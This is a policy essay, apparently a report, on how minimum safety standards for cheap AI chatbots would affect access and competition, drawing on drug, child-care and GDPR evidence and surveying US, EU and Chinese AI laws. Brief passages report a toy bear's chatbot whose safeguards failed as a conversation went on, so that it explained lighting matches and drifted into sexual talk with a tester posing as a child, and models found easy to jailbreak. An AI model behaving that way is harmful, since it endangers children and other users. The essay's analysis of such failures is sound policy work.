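Bennett and Yin (2019) found in *The Market for High-Quality Medicine* that the chain's arrival raised drug quality at existing pharmacies by 5 per cent and cut their prices by 2 per cent. Poorer customers benefited as much as richer ones. A chain can spread the cost of quality control over hundreds of shops, and its name gives customers a signal of quality that a corner shop lacks. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the independents responded by buying from fewer distributors, which suggests they had become choosier.

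The effects are modest and come from one city, but prices and quality both moved in buyers' favor, unlike prices in Chile. A well-known company selling cheap access to open-weight models might put similar pressure on obscure hosts, at least over the kinds of quality that customers care about.

Competition seems to have done less to improve advice. Miller (2018) studied Indian pharmacies partly by sending people who posed as patients. Chains and independents handled childhood diarrhoea and suspected tuberculosis about equally badly in most respects. This finding is more relevant to chatbots, which mostly provide advice.

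### When a failed inspection empties the shelves

From about 2010, American hospitals ran short of many generic injectables, including cancer drugs and anaesthetics. Janet Woodcock and Marta Wosinska, both then at the FDA, argued in 2013 that this happened because buyers couldn't see good manufacturing and didn't reward it. Every approved version of a drug counts as equivalent, so hospitals buy the cheapest, and a plant that spends more on maintenance can't charge more for its drugs.

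Suppose a hospital group buys a million vials a year. A careful plant must charge $2.20 a vial and a careless one $2.00. Each year, the careless plant has a 10 per cent chance of a shutdown that does $5 million of harm, and the careful plant has a 1 per cent chance. Paying the extra $200,000 would prevent $450,000 of expected harm, but the hospitals can't tell which plant is careful, so they buy the $2.00 vials.

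Inspectors enforcing minimum manufacturing standards eventually catch careless plants, but supply can then stop. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found serious failures at an Indian plant that made about half of America's cisplatin, a cheap chemotherapy drug. The company halted production, and many cancer centres ran short the next year. Other makers couldn't quickly fill the gap, partly because years of low prices had left few of them with spare capacity.

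Woodcock and Wosinska wanted buyers to have better information about manufacturing quality. In 2019 a federal task force proposed rating each plant on how well it manages quality, so that hospitals could pay more for a reliable supplier. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, a rating could show differences among plants that meet the legal minimum. The FDA has since tested such assessments with volunteer companies. Others have suggested stockpiles and long-term contracts that reward reliability.

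An AI regulator could face the same choice between tolerating a failure and cutting off people's access. If a widely used cheap model failed a safety test, suspending it would stop every homework helper and customer-service bot built on it. Software is easier to replace than a sterile production line, and many apps could move to another model within days. People who rely on a companion app might find the change much harder.

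## Who loses access, and how many sellers survive, when standards rise?

Chile's test for generics removed about a fifth of the medicines on sale, and the American meat rule cost small plants more per pound than large ones, but neither case shows which customers lost access. Research on American child care does show this. Each state sets minimum standards for day care centres, such as how many infants one worker may look after or how much education the director needs, and the states have changed these rules at different times.

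Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, tracked individual childcare centres and local markets over several years. States with richer or more anxious parents may regulate more and also have better centres anyway, so Hotz and Xiao compared the same places before and after a rule change, which removes any difference that stays fixed over time. Regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in lower-income markets, and raised the quality of care, especially in higher-income ones. Requiring one fewer infant per worker cut the number of centres in an average market by roughly a tenth.

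Suppose a childcare worker earns $36,000 a year. If she looks after five infants, each family pays $7,200 towards her wages. If the law allows only four, each pays $9,000, or $150 more a month. Parents in a rich suburb can pay this, and their children get more attention. In a poor town some parents can't, so the centre has empty cots and may close. If it closes, parents who could have paid lose it too.

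### Injuries among children who stayed and children who left

Currie and Hotz (2001), in *Accidents Will Happen?*, an early draft of a paper published in 2004, asked whether child-care rules prevent injuries. They followed 6,828 children aged one to five as state rules changed, using mothers' reports in a national survey of accidents that needed medical attention. When a state began to require at least a high-school education for the people in charge of child care, the chance of an accident in any three months fell by 2.1 percentage points, or 72 per cent of the 2.9 per cent average. The benefit went mainly to children under four, and it was larger when the mother worked, as one would expect if the rule acted through child care.

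The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The survey recorded care arrangements for only some children aged one to three, and in its figures about 8 per cent of accidents happened to children in centres and about 27 per cent to children in other non-maternal care. Even a rule that made every carer perfectly safe could hardly have prevented 72 per cent of accidents when only 35 per cent happened to children in care. Currie and Hotz suggest that trained carers may also teach parents about hazards, but that could explain only part of the gap.

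A second test used death records, which don't depend on a mother's memory. It compared children under five with children aged five to nine, who are less affected by day care rules. The education rule had no significant effect on deaths from cancer or among car passengers, as expected, since day care shouldn't affect either. It prevented about 3.6 per cent of the other accidental deaths among under-fives. If a fifth of those deaths happen in child care, as the best evidence suggested, the rule prevented about 18 per cent of the deaths there.

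Currie and Hotz's draft estimates that requiring better-educated staff would prevent 7.8 deaths per 100,000 children, compared with 215 deaths without the rule. These figures appear to be per million instead, because the draft also lists 1,798 accidental deaths among 11.75 million children aged one to three, or about 15 per 100,000. The draft estimates that the rule would cost up to $30.7 million a year per 100,000 children, or $3.9 million per life saved. If the deaths are per million, the cost is $39 million per life saved. The rule would also prevent about 8,350 treated injuries per 100,000 children. The draft estimates $1,650 in medical bills and lost wages per injury, so this would offset about $13.8 million of the cost.

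Other children lost their places. The education rule made white children and the children of better-educated mothers less likely to attend a centre. Compulsory insurance reduced attendance in every group the researchers could examine, and frequent inspections made black children less likely to be in any kind of child care. Neither insurance nor inspections reliably reduced accidents, although both seem more directly related to safety than an education requirement does. Pedestrian deaths among young children also rose under the education rule. Currie and Hotz think this may be because the rule pushed some children into informal care, where a carer might take them along on errands.

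NBER's *Child Care Regulations Yield Mixed Results* (2001), which summarized an earlier version of the study, reported that black children were more likely to lose out overall because they were more likely to leave regulated care when its cost rose. The published article, *Accidents will happen?* (2004), kept the main finding that requiring more education for directors led to fewer injuries. It also found that this requirement, frequent inspections and limits on the number of children per teacher all pushed some children out of regulated care.

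Whether such a rule makes children safer overall depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Currie and Hotz cite a study of Atlanta in which 14.3 of every 100 children in day care had an injury that needed treatment each year, compared with 35 in the community at large. On these figures, if a rule cut injuries in centres by a fifth, the gain would disappear once 12 per cent of the children moved to ordinary care. The gap was far smaller in Currie and Hotz's own survey, where accident rates were 2.8 per cent a quarter in centres and 3.1 per cent elsewhere, so about 65 per cent would have to leave to cancel the gain. The Atlanta comparison probably exaggerates the danger of leaving, because a child spends only part of the day in a centre and the community figure covers every hour.

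### Apps after the European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is a minimum standard for handling personal data. It covers any firm that processes the data of EU residents, wherever the firm is based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of yearly revenue, whichever is larger.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, from 2016 to 2019. The store had about 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

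The apps that left made up a third of the store but only about 3.3 per cent of usage. The law was aimed at apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, and 30 per cent of these left within a quarter, compared with 16 per cent of the others. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

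Janßen and colleagues argue that the greater loss was the apps that never appeared. The share of usage that went to each new generation of apps fell by 45 per cent, almost as much as the number of new apps, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent. Developers could therefore foresee success only slightly; otherwise the law would have discouraged only apps that would have failed, and usage would hardly have changed. The researchers estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. This estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, but the improvement was modest. About 44 per cent of new apps asked for sensitive permissions after the law, down from about 50 per cent, and some of that fall continued an earlier trend.

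Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, object that Google removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it had already begun removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Google Play had gone ten years without a clean-up on this scale, so it had accumulated many abandoned apps and copies of popular ones. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 in one day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, lost about a tenth of its apps before the law and another tenth after it. Downloads from the app stores rose by about 16 per cent that year.

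This objection seriously weakens the evidence on departures. Janßen and colleagues found that 42 per cent of apps from EU developers left in the year after the law, but so did between 38 and 50 per cent of apps from six distant countries, including Japan and India. They concluded that the law had affected the whole world, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern. Their evidence on new apps is stronger because the number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by half, which Google's clean-up can't explain. The estimated loss to users still assumes that the law caused the entire fall in new apps, so it is probably too high.

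Google's clean-up was a private minimum standard, and it seems to have done little harm to users. A market with millions of products can lose many of the worst ones and still meet everyone's needs. Child care is different because parents can use only nearby centres.

### Why customers moved to the biggest suppliers

Websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising space, host videos and count visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, visited more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15 per cent fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors.

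By the end of the year, both figures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, which regulators had criticised most. Sites still used 6 per cent fewer advertising vendors, and that market was 6 per cent more concentrated. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same pattern. Weak enforcement probably explains part of the recovery, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites had also been adding vendors for years, so usage might have recovered in any case. Enforcing the law from the first day could have had a more lasting effect.

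Customers' decisions, as well as vendors' costs, caused these changes. A website that fears a fine has a reason to drop a small vendor even if that vendor obeys the law, because the website can't easily check compliance. Similarly, an app maker that was responsible for its model's safety might move from a small discount host to OpenAI.

Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than those with a large share or none. They suggest this is because the fine depends on worldwide revenue. A country that copied this design for AI could lose access to some services, because a provider with few customers there would risk a fine based on its worldwide sales.

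### The same bill for a small app and a large one

Suppose a minimum standard for chatbots costs each seller $500,000 a year for testing, records and a compliance officer. The table applies this cost to each of three services whose users each send 600 short messages a month.

| | Small app | Popular app | Big free tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 700 | 139,000 | 100 million |
| Requests per year | 5 million | 1 billion | 720 billion |
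| Compliance cost per request | 10 cents | 0.05 cents | 0.00007 cents |
| Compliance cost per user per month | $60 | 30 cents | 0.04 cents |

The $500,000 compliance cost would barely affect the big company. The popular app would pay more for compliance than for generating its answers, since a short exchange with GPT-6 Luna costs 0.03 cents. The small app would have to close unless its customers would pay an extra $60 a month. An app that charges $10 a month and keeps $4 of it after other costs needs about 10,400 subscribers to cover the $500,000 in a year.

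Much of this cost might be avoidable. If the provider had already tested the model and the app maker had to test only its own changes, at $20,000 a year, the small app's cost would fall from $60 per user to $2.40. That might still be too much for a homework helper, but a medical chatbot could probably afford it.

Lawmakers often exempt small firms, including in AI law, and evidence from Google Play supports exempting services with few users. Only about 5 per cent of new apps reached 100,000 installations within a year, so a rule that began at that point would spare the rest while their makers found out whether anyone wanted them. But a companion app with 20,000 teenage users could do a lot of damage before the rule applied. An exemption for small sellers therefore makes more sense for rules on wrong answers than for rules on harm to children or help with weapons, where one failure can be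 very serious.

### Who relies on cheap AI

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper by OpenAI researchers and outside economists. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The Financial Times reported that October that about 5 per cent of users paid. So a large and growing number of people in poorer countries probably depend on the free tier.

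For now, though, AI users are better off than average. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that countries with 1 per cent more income per person used its Claude models about 0.7 per cent more per person. A Pew Research Center survey in early 2025 found that about half of American college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 per cent of adults with no education beyond high school.

Poorer users are more likely to use the riskier services. Pew surveyed American teenagers in the autumn of 2025 and found that 62 per cent of those in households earning at least $75,000 a year used ChatGPT, compared with 52 per cent in poorer households. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, was used by 7 per cent of the richer group and 14 per cent of the poorer one. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that November. A strict standard for companion apps would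 protect poorer teenagers most, but it would also reduce their access most, because they use these apps more than richer teenagers do.

### Could a big company keep its free tier?

At the high estimate of 3.6 cents per user, extra safety computing for 100 million free users would cost $3.6 million a month. That is less than 4 per cent of the $100 million a month the same company would earn if it had five million subscribers paying $20 each. One $1 human review for every 10,000 exchanges would add 6 cents per user, bringing the total to almost a tenth of subscription revenue. A company could absorb this cost if its free users were likely to subscribe later.

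Advertising could also cover the cost. OpenAI began testing advertisements with American users of its Free and Go tiers in early 2026. If an advertiser pays $10 for a thousand views, four advertisements a month would cover a user's 3.6 cents. In a country where a thousand views sell for 50 cents, it would take 72 advertisements, and users there are also less likely to subscribe. A company that closed its free tier in some countries would probably start with the poorest.

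Language creates a similar problem. A safety test in English can't show how a model replies to a suicidal user in Wolof, so a thorough standard would require separate tests. An annual $500,000 test costs half a cent per user for a language with 100 million users and $2.50 per user for one with 200,000. The company might stop offering the smaller language. A regulator could avoid this by paying for those tests, much as free testing in the Chilean model saved some of the smaller drug makers.

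### What people would use instead

As with child care, the effect on safety depends on what people use instead. Someone who lost a free chatbot might do without, which is harmless if they used it to write birthday rhymes. Others might switch to an older model still sold elsewhere. That would clearly make misuse easier, since even the cheap GPT-6 Luna is much harder to trick into giving dangerous help with biology than the previous generation's paid model.

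A third option is to download an open-weight model and run it at home. Each message costs only the electricity, and no company watches for dangerous requests. But it takes a fairly good computer and some patience, which a scammer is more likely to have than a worried parent with an old phone. So people who misuse AI would get around a minimum standard more easily than the people it was meant to protect.

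Suppose 1,000 people use a cheap companion app, and 20 of them receive a seriously harmful reply each year. A minimum standard cuts this to 10 in every 1,000 for those who stay, but an app without safeguards harms 60 in every 1,000. The standard reduces harm as long as fewer than a fifth of the users move to the app without safeguards. Those who give up on companion apps avoid harmful replies, though some will be lonelier.

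### Safety as an opening for new firms

Most of the evidence suggests that minimum standards favour large sellers, but *Safety vs. Performance*, a theoretical paper by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, describes a way safety demands can help small ones. In the paper's model, an established company suffers more reputational damage than a newcomer if its AI behaves badly, so it has to meet a stricter safety level. Training for safety reduces performance, so the newcomer gives up less performance and can match the established company with far less data. Tsoy notes that the paper is about barriers to entry and doesn't examine how much incentive established firms have to spend on safety.

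Suppose every tenfold increase in training data adds 10 points to a model's performance score. An established company with 10 billion examples would score 100, but its strict safety level lowers that to 90. A newcomer whose looser safety level lowers its score by only 2 points could match that with about 1.6 billion examples, enough to score 92 before the deduction. If the law held both firms to the established company's safety level, the newcomer would need 10 billion.

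In this example, the established company already met the standard, so the law would cost it nothing and would protect it from competition. An exemption for newcomers would keep the market open, but only by letting them sell customers a less safe model.

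## Which laws already set minimum standards for cheap AI?

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the duties in these two laws on AI catastrophes apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that took in more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a frontier model. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations. Hardly any toy maker or homework app will meet either condition. Even a very large discount host falls outside the RAISE Act, because its text, as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it, covers whoever trained a model, not whoever runs it.

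New York weakened its law before it took effect, as the table shows. The details come from *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ and over $100 million of computing, or distilled from a frontier model | Over 10²⁶ calculations |
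| Companies with the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $5 million of computing on one model and over $100 million in total | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

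The ban on risky releases was the only part that worked like a minimum standard. Without it, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. In effect, each company sets its own minimum standard. Leland feared that a profession would set its own standard too high, but a company whose standard binds only itself is tempted to set it too low.

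Both laws also cover only a few kinds of harm. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to a thousand people in separate conversations would not count as a catastrophic risk.

Illinois went further than New York on audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and also focuses on the biggest companies. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, none of which is a small, cheap seller,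 had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

### Do these laws reach a big company's cheap model?

The frontier laws may not cover even the free tiers of the largest companies. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That figure includes the later stages of training, which the laws also count, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still be above that threshold.

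If models near the frontier can stay below the threshold, small ones such as GPT-6 Luna probably do too, though OpenAI doesn't disclose Luna's figure. Training one model above the threshold makes a company a large frontier developer, but it must publish a risk assessment only for models above the threshold.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have closed part of this gap because it covered models distilled from a frontier model. If a company trained a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, then used its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10²⁵, that version could have covered both. The amended version appears to cover only the large model, although most people would use the small one.

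OpenAI included Luna in its safety reports this year anyway, so the gap hasn't yet deprived the public of much information. But a company under price pressure could stop publishing such reports for its cheapest model without breaking either law.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test the model against attacks, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. Providers that don't comply face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply regardless of the company's revenue.

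The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider, among other factors, how many people and businesses use the model. For cheap AI, the number of users is a better test than computing power, since a small but very popular model can do a lot of harm. This test still leaves out small companion apps, whose makers usually don't train their own models.

### China's pass marks

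China comes closest to a minimum quality standard in the economist's sense, with numerical pass marks that apply to both free and paid services. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and register it. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that sets out what the assessment should contain. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025 and takes the same approach. The T means that the standard is recommended, but a company that ignores it will struggle to register.

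The 2024 document tells companies to build banks of questions, draw samples from them and meet these marks:

| Type of question | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

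The last row limits how often a service may refuse questions it should answer, which none of the American laws does. Those questions must include some on China's political system, history and culture, so the service can't simply avoid politics.

The standard defines safety differently from the comparison of ChatGPT's tiers. Its general test covers 31 risks, including discrimination and breaches of privacy, and the list starts with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The refusal questions cover only the political and discrimination groups, and the pass marks don't require a model to withstand jailbreaks. DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the Chinese public under these rules, yet American government testers found its models very easy to jailbreak. The testers assessed the models, while China's rules apply to the service around them, so DeepSeek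 could meet the rules and still have models that are easy to jailbreak. But this shows that a pass mark protects people only against the harms its questions cover.

A small firm might struggle to write 3,000 questions and keep them up to date. China reduces this burden for apps that simply call a registered model by putting them through a lighter process with local officials. According to the national internet regulator, 302 services had registered in full by the end of 2024, and another 105 apps or features had used the lighter process.

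### Chatbots that act as companions

American state laws on companion chatbots apply according to what the product does, so they cover small sellers that the laws on frontier models miss. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with such laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Eichen, in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, notes that the duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, even if it runs on another company's model.

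All twelve laws require the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and the operator to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to a crisis service. New York's law requires the disclosure at the start of a session and every three hours thereafter, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires the disclosure only where a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human. It also bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a suicide protocol and requires them to publish the protocol's details.

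Like the early midwifery laws, these rules target a few dangerous failures and cost little to follow. The developer of a small app can add a notice and a hotline number in an afternoon. Reliably detecting suicidal users is harder, and most of the laws let operators decide how to do it.

Ten of the twelve add duties towards minors, such as blocking sexual content and discouraging dependence. In most states these apply only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is under 18. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports criticism that this frees a company from these duties when a minor uses a free chatbot without an account. The Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objects that companies can't verify age without invading privacy. This matters most for free services, since a subscriber has at least given the company a payment card.

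Connecticut has a stricter rule, which forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful conversations. Read literally, this could bar almost every chatbot, since even the best models sometimes fail. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test in 2025 because he feared it would lead to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots, according to the Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

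In September 2026 Newsom signed a more detailed law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It replaces SB 243's rules on minors, and its main duties start on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits children must turn off the chatbot's long-term memory and push notifications by default, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

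Operators must assess and reduce the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. This partly solves the problem of products that change after approval. If the law had been in force in October 2026 and had covered ChatGPT, OpenAI would probably have had to do a new assessment and take some steps to reduce the risks before releasing GPT-6 Luna, which scored much worse than its predecessor on teenagers' emotional reliance.

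*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes Adam's Law as the only law in the country that requires independent child safety audits. The first audits are due by 2029, but operators with less than $500 million in revenue don't need one until 2032. So a small companion app must follow the same rules as OpenAI for years before any outsider has to check that it does. Small operators would struggle to pay for audits, but they have the least reputation to lose, and poorer teenagers use Character.AI more than richer ones. A cheaper audit for small operators, perhaps paid for by the state, would have protected those teenagers better than a delay.

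Until then, the law has to rely on the threat of penalties to make small operators comply. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and an injured child can sue. At the lower rate, a violation that affected 200 children could cost $1 million. That would worry a solvent company, but many small app operators couldn't pay it.

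### New York's wider rule for minors

New York's chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, has no exemption for small firms. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law covers any generative AI system that keeps up a conversation in ordinary language, except tools that can't stray from a narrow purpose such as customer service or research (New York State Senate, 2026). It bans twelve "unsafe" features when a minor is using the chatbot, including flattery, claims of human emotion, encouragement of secrecy, and any use of personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier.

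An operator may offer these features only to users it has checked are adults, and ticking a box that says "I am over 18" isn't enough. Operators therefore have to treat people who skip the check as children. This closes the gap for free users without accounts, but adults who won't prove their age also lose the features. A lonely pensioner, for example, could find that his free chatbot no longer remembers his wife's illness from one day to the next.

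Opponents' main complaint was the law's breadth. While the bill was pending, the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that the bill's definition covered AI tutors, language-learning tools and aids for disabled people, which don't pose the danger the bill was meant to address. A homework app can probably use the exception for research or technical help if it refuses to discuss anything else. That is a simple change for a homework app, but many students find the free version of ChatGPT useful because it can discuss any subject.

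Several of the banned features are also hard to define. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, who asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Telling a child that her essay is good, for example, could be flattery or honest feedback. A large company can hire lawyers to work out what the law allows, while a small one may leave New York or ban minors. Colorado's attorney general has tried to reduce similar uncertainty about that state's law. Rules proposed in August 2026 list what officials would consider when judging whether an operator's measures were reasonable, such as its testing, its monitoring and how well its safeguards work.

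### The bear called Kumma

The states have gone furthest with talking toys, which two of them now ban. The campaign began in 2025, when US PIRG, a consumer group, tested several toys with chatbots inside. One was FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear that sold for about $100 and ran on an OpenAI model. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) reports that the bear told a tester posing as a child where to find knives and matches, explained step by step how to light a match, and drifted into sexual conversation. Its safeguards worked at first but failed as the conversation went on.

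After PIRG published its findings, FoloToy withdrew its Kumma bear and ran a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its rules. When the bear came back, it no longer explained how to start a fire or talked about sex. No regulator had ordered any of this. OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because it supplied the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do the same to people who have already downloaded it.

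PIRG tested toys again in 2026, with mixed results. Giella (2026), in *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*, reports that the $300 robot Miko 3 had become "much less clingy" and let parents turn off its chatbot. A rocket-shaped plush toy from Curio had strong safeguards, but it listened to everything around it while switched on. PIRG confirmed that Kumma's weak safeguards had improved, but said it was now harder to tell which model the bear used. The $199 Ily Yeti, a soft toy that its maker advertised as calm and safe, cost twice as much as Kumma but was no safer, and it produced dangerous and mature content.

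### Two bans and the case against them

California acted first with SB 867, which passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, the same day as Adam's Law. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. It defines a toy as a product for play by children under 16. Anyone who breaks the ban faces the same lawsuits as an operator of a companion chatbot.

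New York followed on 24 November, when Hochul signed a five-year ban on making, distributing or selling chatbot toys, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. A company that kept one banned $100 bear on sale for 30 days could owe $450,000. The state doesn't have to prove that a child was harmed. The ban starts on the ninetieth day after signing, 22 February 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026), so shops could still sell these toys over Christmas.

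New York uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which covers products for children aged 12 or younger. Its definition of an AI companion comes from its earlier chatbot law and covers only systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. A toy that erased its memory when switched off might therefore remain legal, even if it explained how to light a match.

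Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, opposed the California ban while it was still a bill. He thinks the Kumma case shows that public testing works, since PIRG found the fault, named the toy and got it fixed within weeks. He also argues that a ban gives companies no reason to make their toys safer, because it treats careful and careless companies alike. He says it would leave lawmakers in 2031 knowing as little as they do now, because researchers can't study long-term use of a toy that nobody may sell.

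Hinduja also thinks lawmakers chose the wrong target. In a national survey that he and Justin Patchin published in 2026, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those reported at least one harmful experience. These conversations happen on phones and tablets, where parents can't easily see them. A toy is easier to regulate because it has an identifiable manufacturer and sometimes an app that shows parents the transcript. Hinduja prefers the approach of Cambridge researchers who watched 14 young children play with an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and replied that it was a happy little bot. The researchers called for enforceable standards, tests with real children before release, and clear labels.

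Supporters of the bans reply that these standards don't exist yet and that children shouldn't be test subjects in the meantime. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, wants time to extend the state's strict toy safety laws, which cover choking hazards and toxic materials, to software, according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. R.J. Cross of PIRG also defends New York's ban as a pause and accepts that there could be room for toys that actually teach. She told Giella that toy makers had shown for a second year that they can't always add the right safeguards to a model designed for adults.

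The 2026 tests weaken the argument Hinduja bases on Kumma. Bad publicity led to a fix for that bear, but a year later the Yeti had the same kind of fault, so other makers hadn't learned enough from the scandal. Families also lose little from the bans, since ordinary toys are a safe substitute. His point about incentives is weaker while toy makers can still sell in 48 states and abroad, where a good safety record is valuable.

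His point about research is stronger. California's ban on manufacture has no exception for a university that wants to build a prototype. According to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, a task force would study the toys during New York's ban. The first version of the bill required such a study, but the amended text does not. Without one, the ban could end in 2032 with no standard to replace it, and lawmakers would probably be tempted to extend it.

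California's two September laws also seem inconsistent. From 2027, an eight-year-old will legally be able to use a chatbot on a tablet, subject to time limits and other safeguards, but the same chatbot with the same personality will be illegal in a toy bear. One could defend the difference on the grounds that a child who loses an app can easily find a worse one. But that argument also supports the kind of standard Hinduja wants for toys, once someone has written it.

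### Federal pressure and early enforcement

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws but has not yet overridden these. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that in December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also set up a group in the Justice Department to bring the lawsuits, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to pass a law overriding the states. Cooley advised companies to keep obeying both frontier laws until Congress or a court acts.

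By late October, Congress had still done little to regulate AI, according to Levy. Trump's order proposed a federal override of state AI laws but exempted child safety, so the rules on chatbots and toys look less likely to be overridden than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Congress did override those two frontier laws, users of cheap AI would lose little protection, because the laws barely apply to it.

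Most of the state laws are too new to have measurable effects, and the best-known lawsuits rely on older laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection law. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Kentucky's attorney general had already brought a chatbot case under laws on data privacy and unfair business practices. These older laws have no threshold for computing power, so a state could use them against a $5 companion app as well as OpenAI if it considered the case worth bringing.

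## Can a standard for AI be enforced, and would labels or liability do better?

Most of the state laws on companion chatbots let the operator decide how to detect a user in danger. A real minimum standard would need an outsider to measure the safeguards, and the results would have to hold up if a company challenged them to keep its product on the market.

### Five scorers and one set of answers

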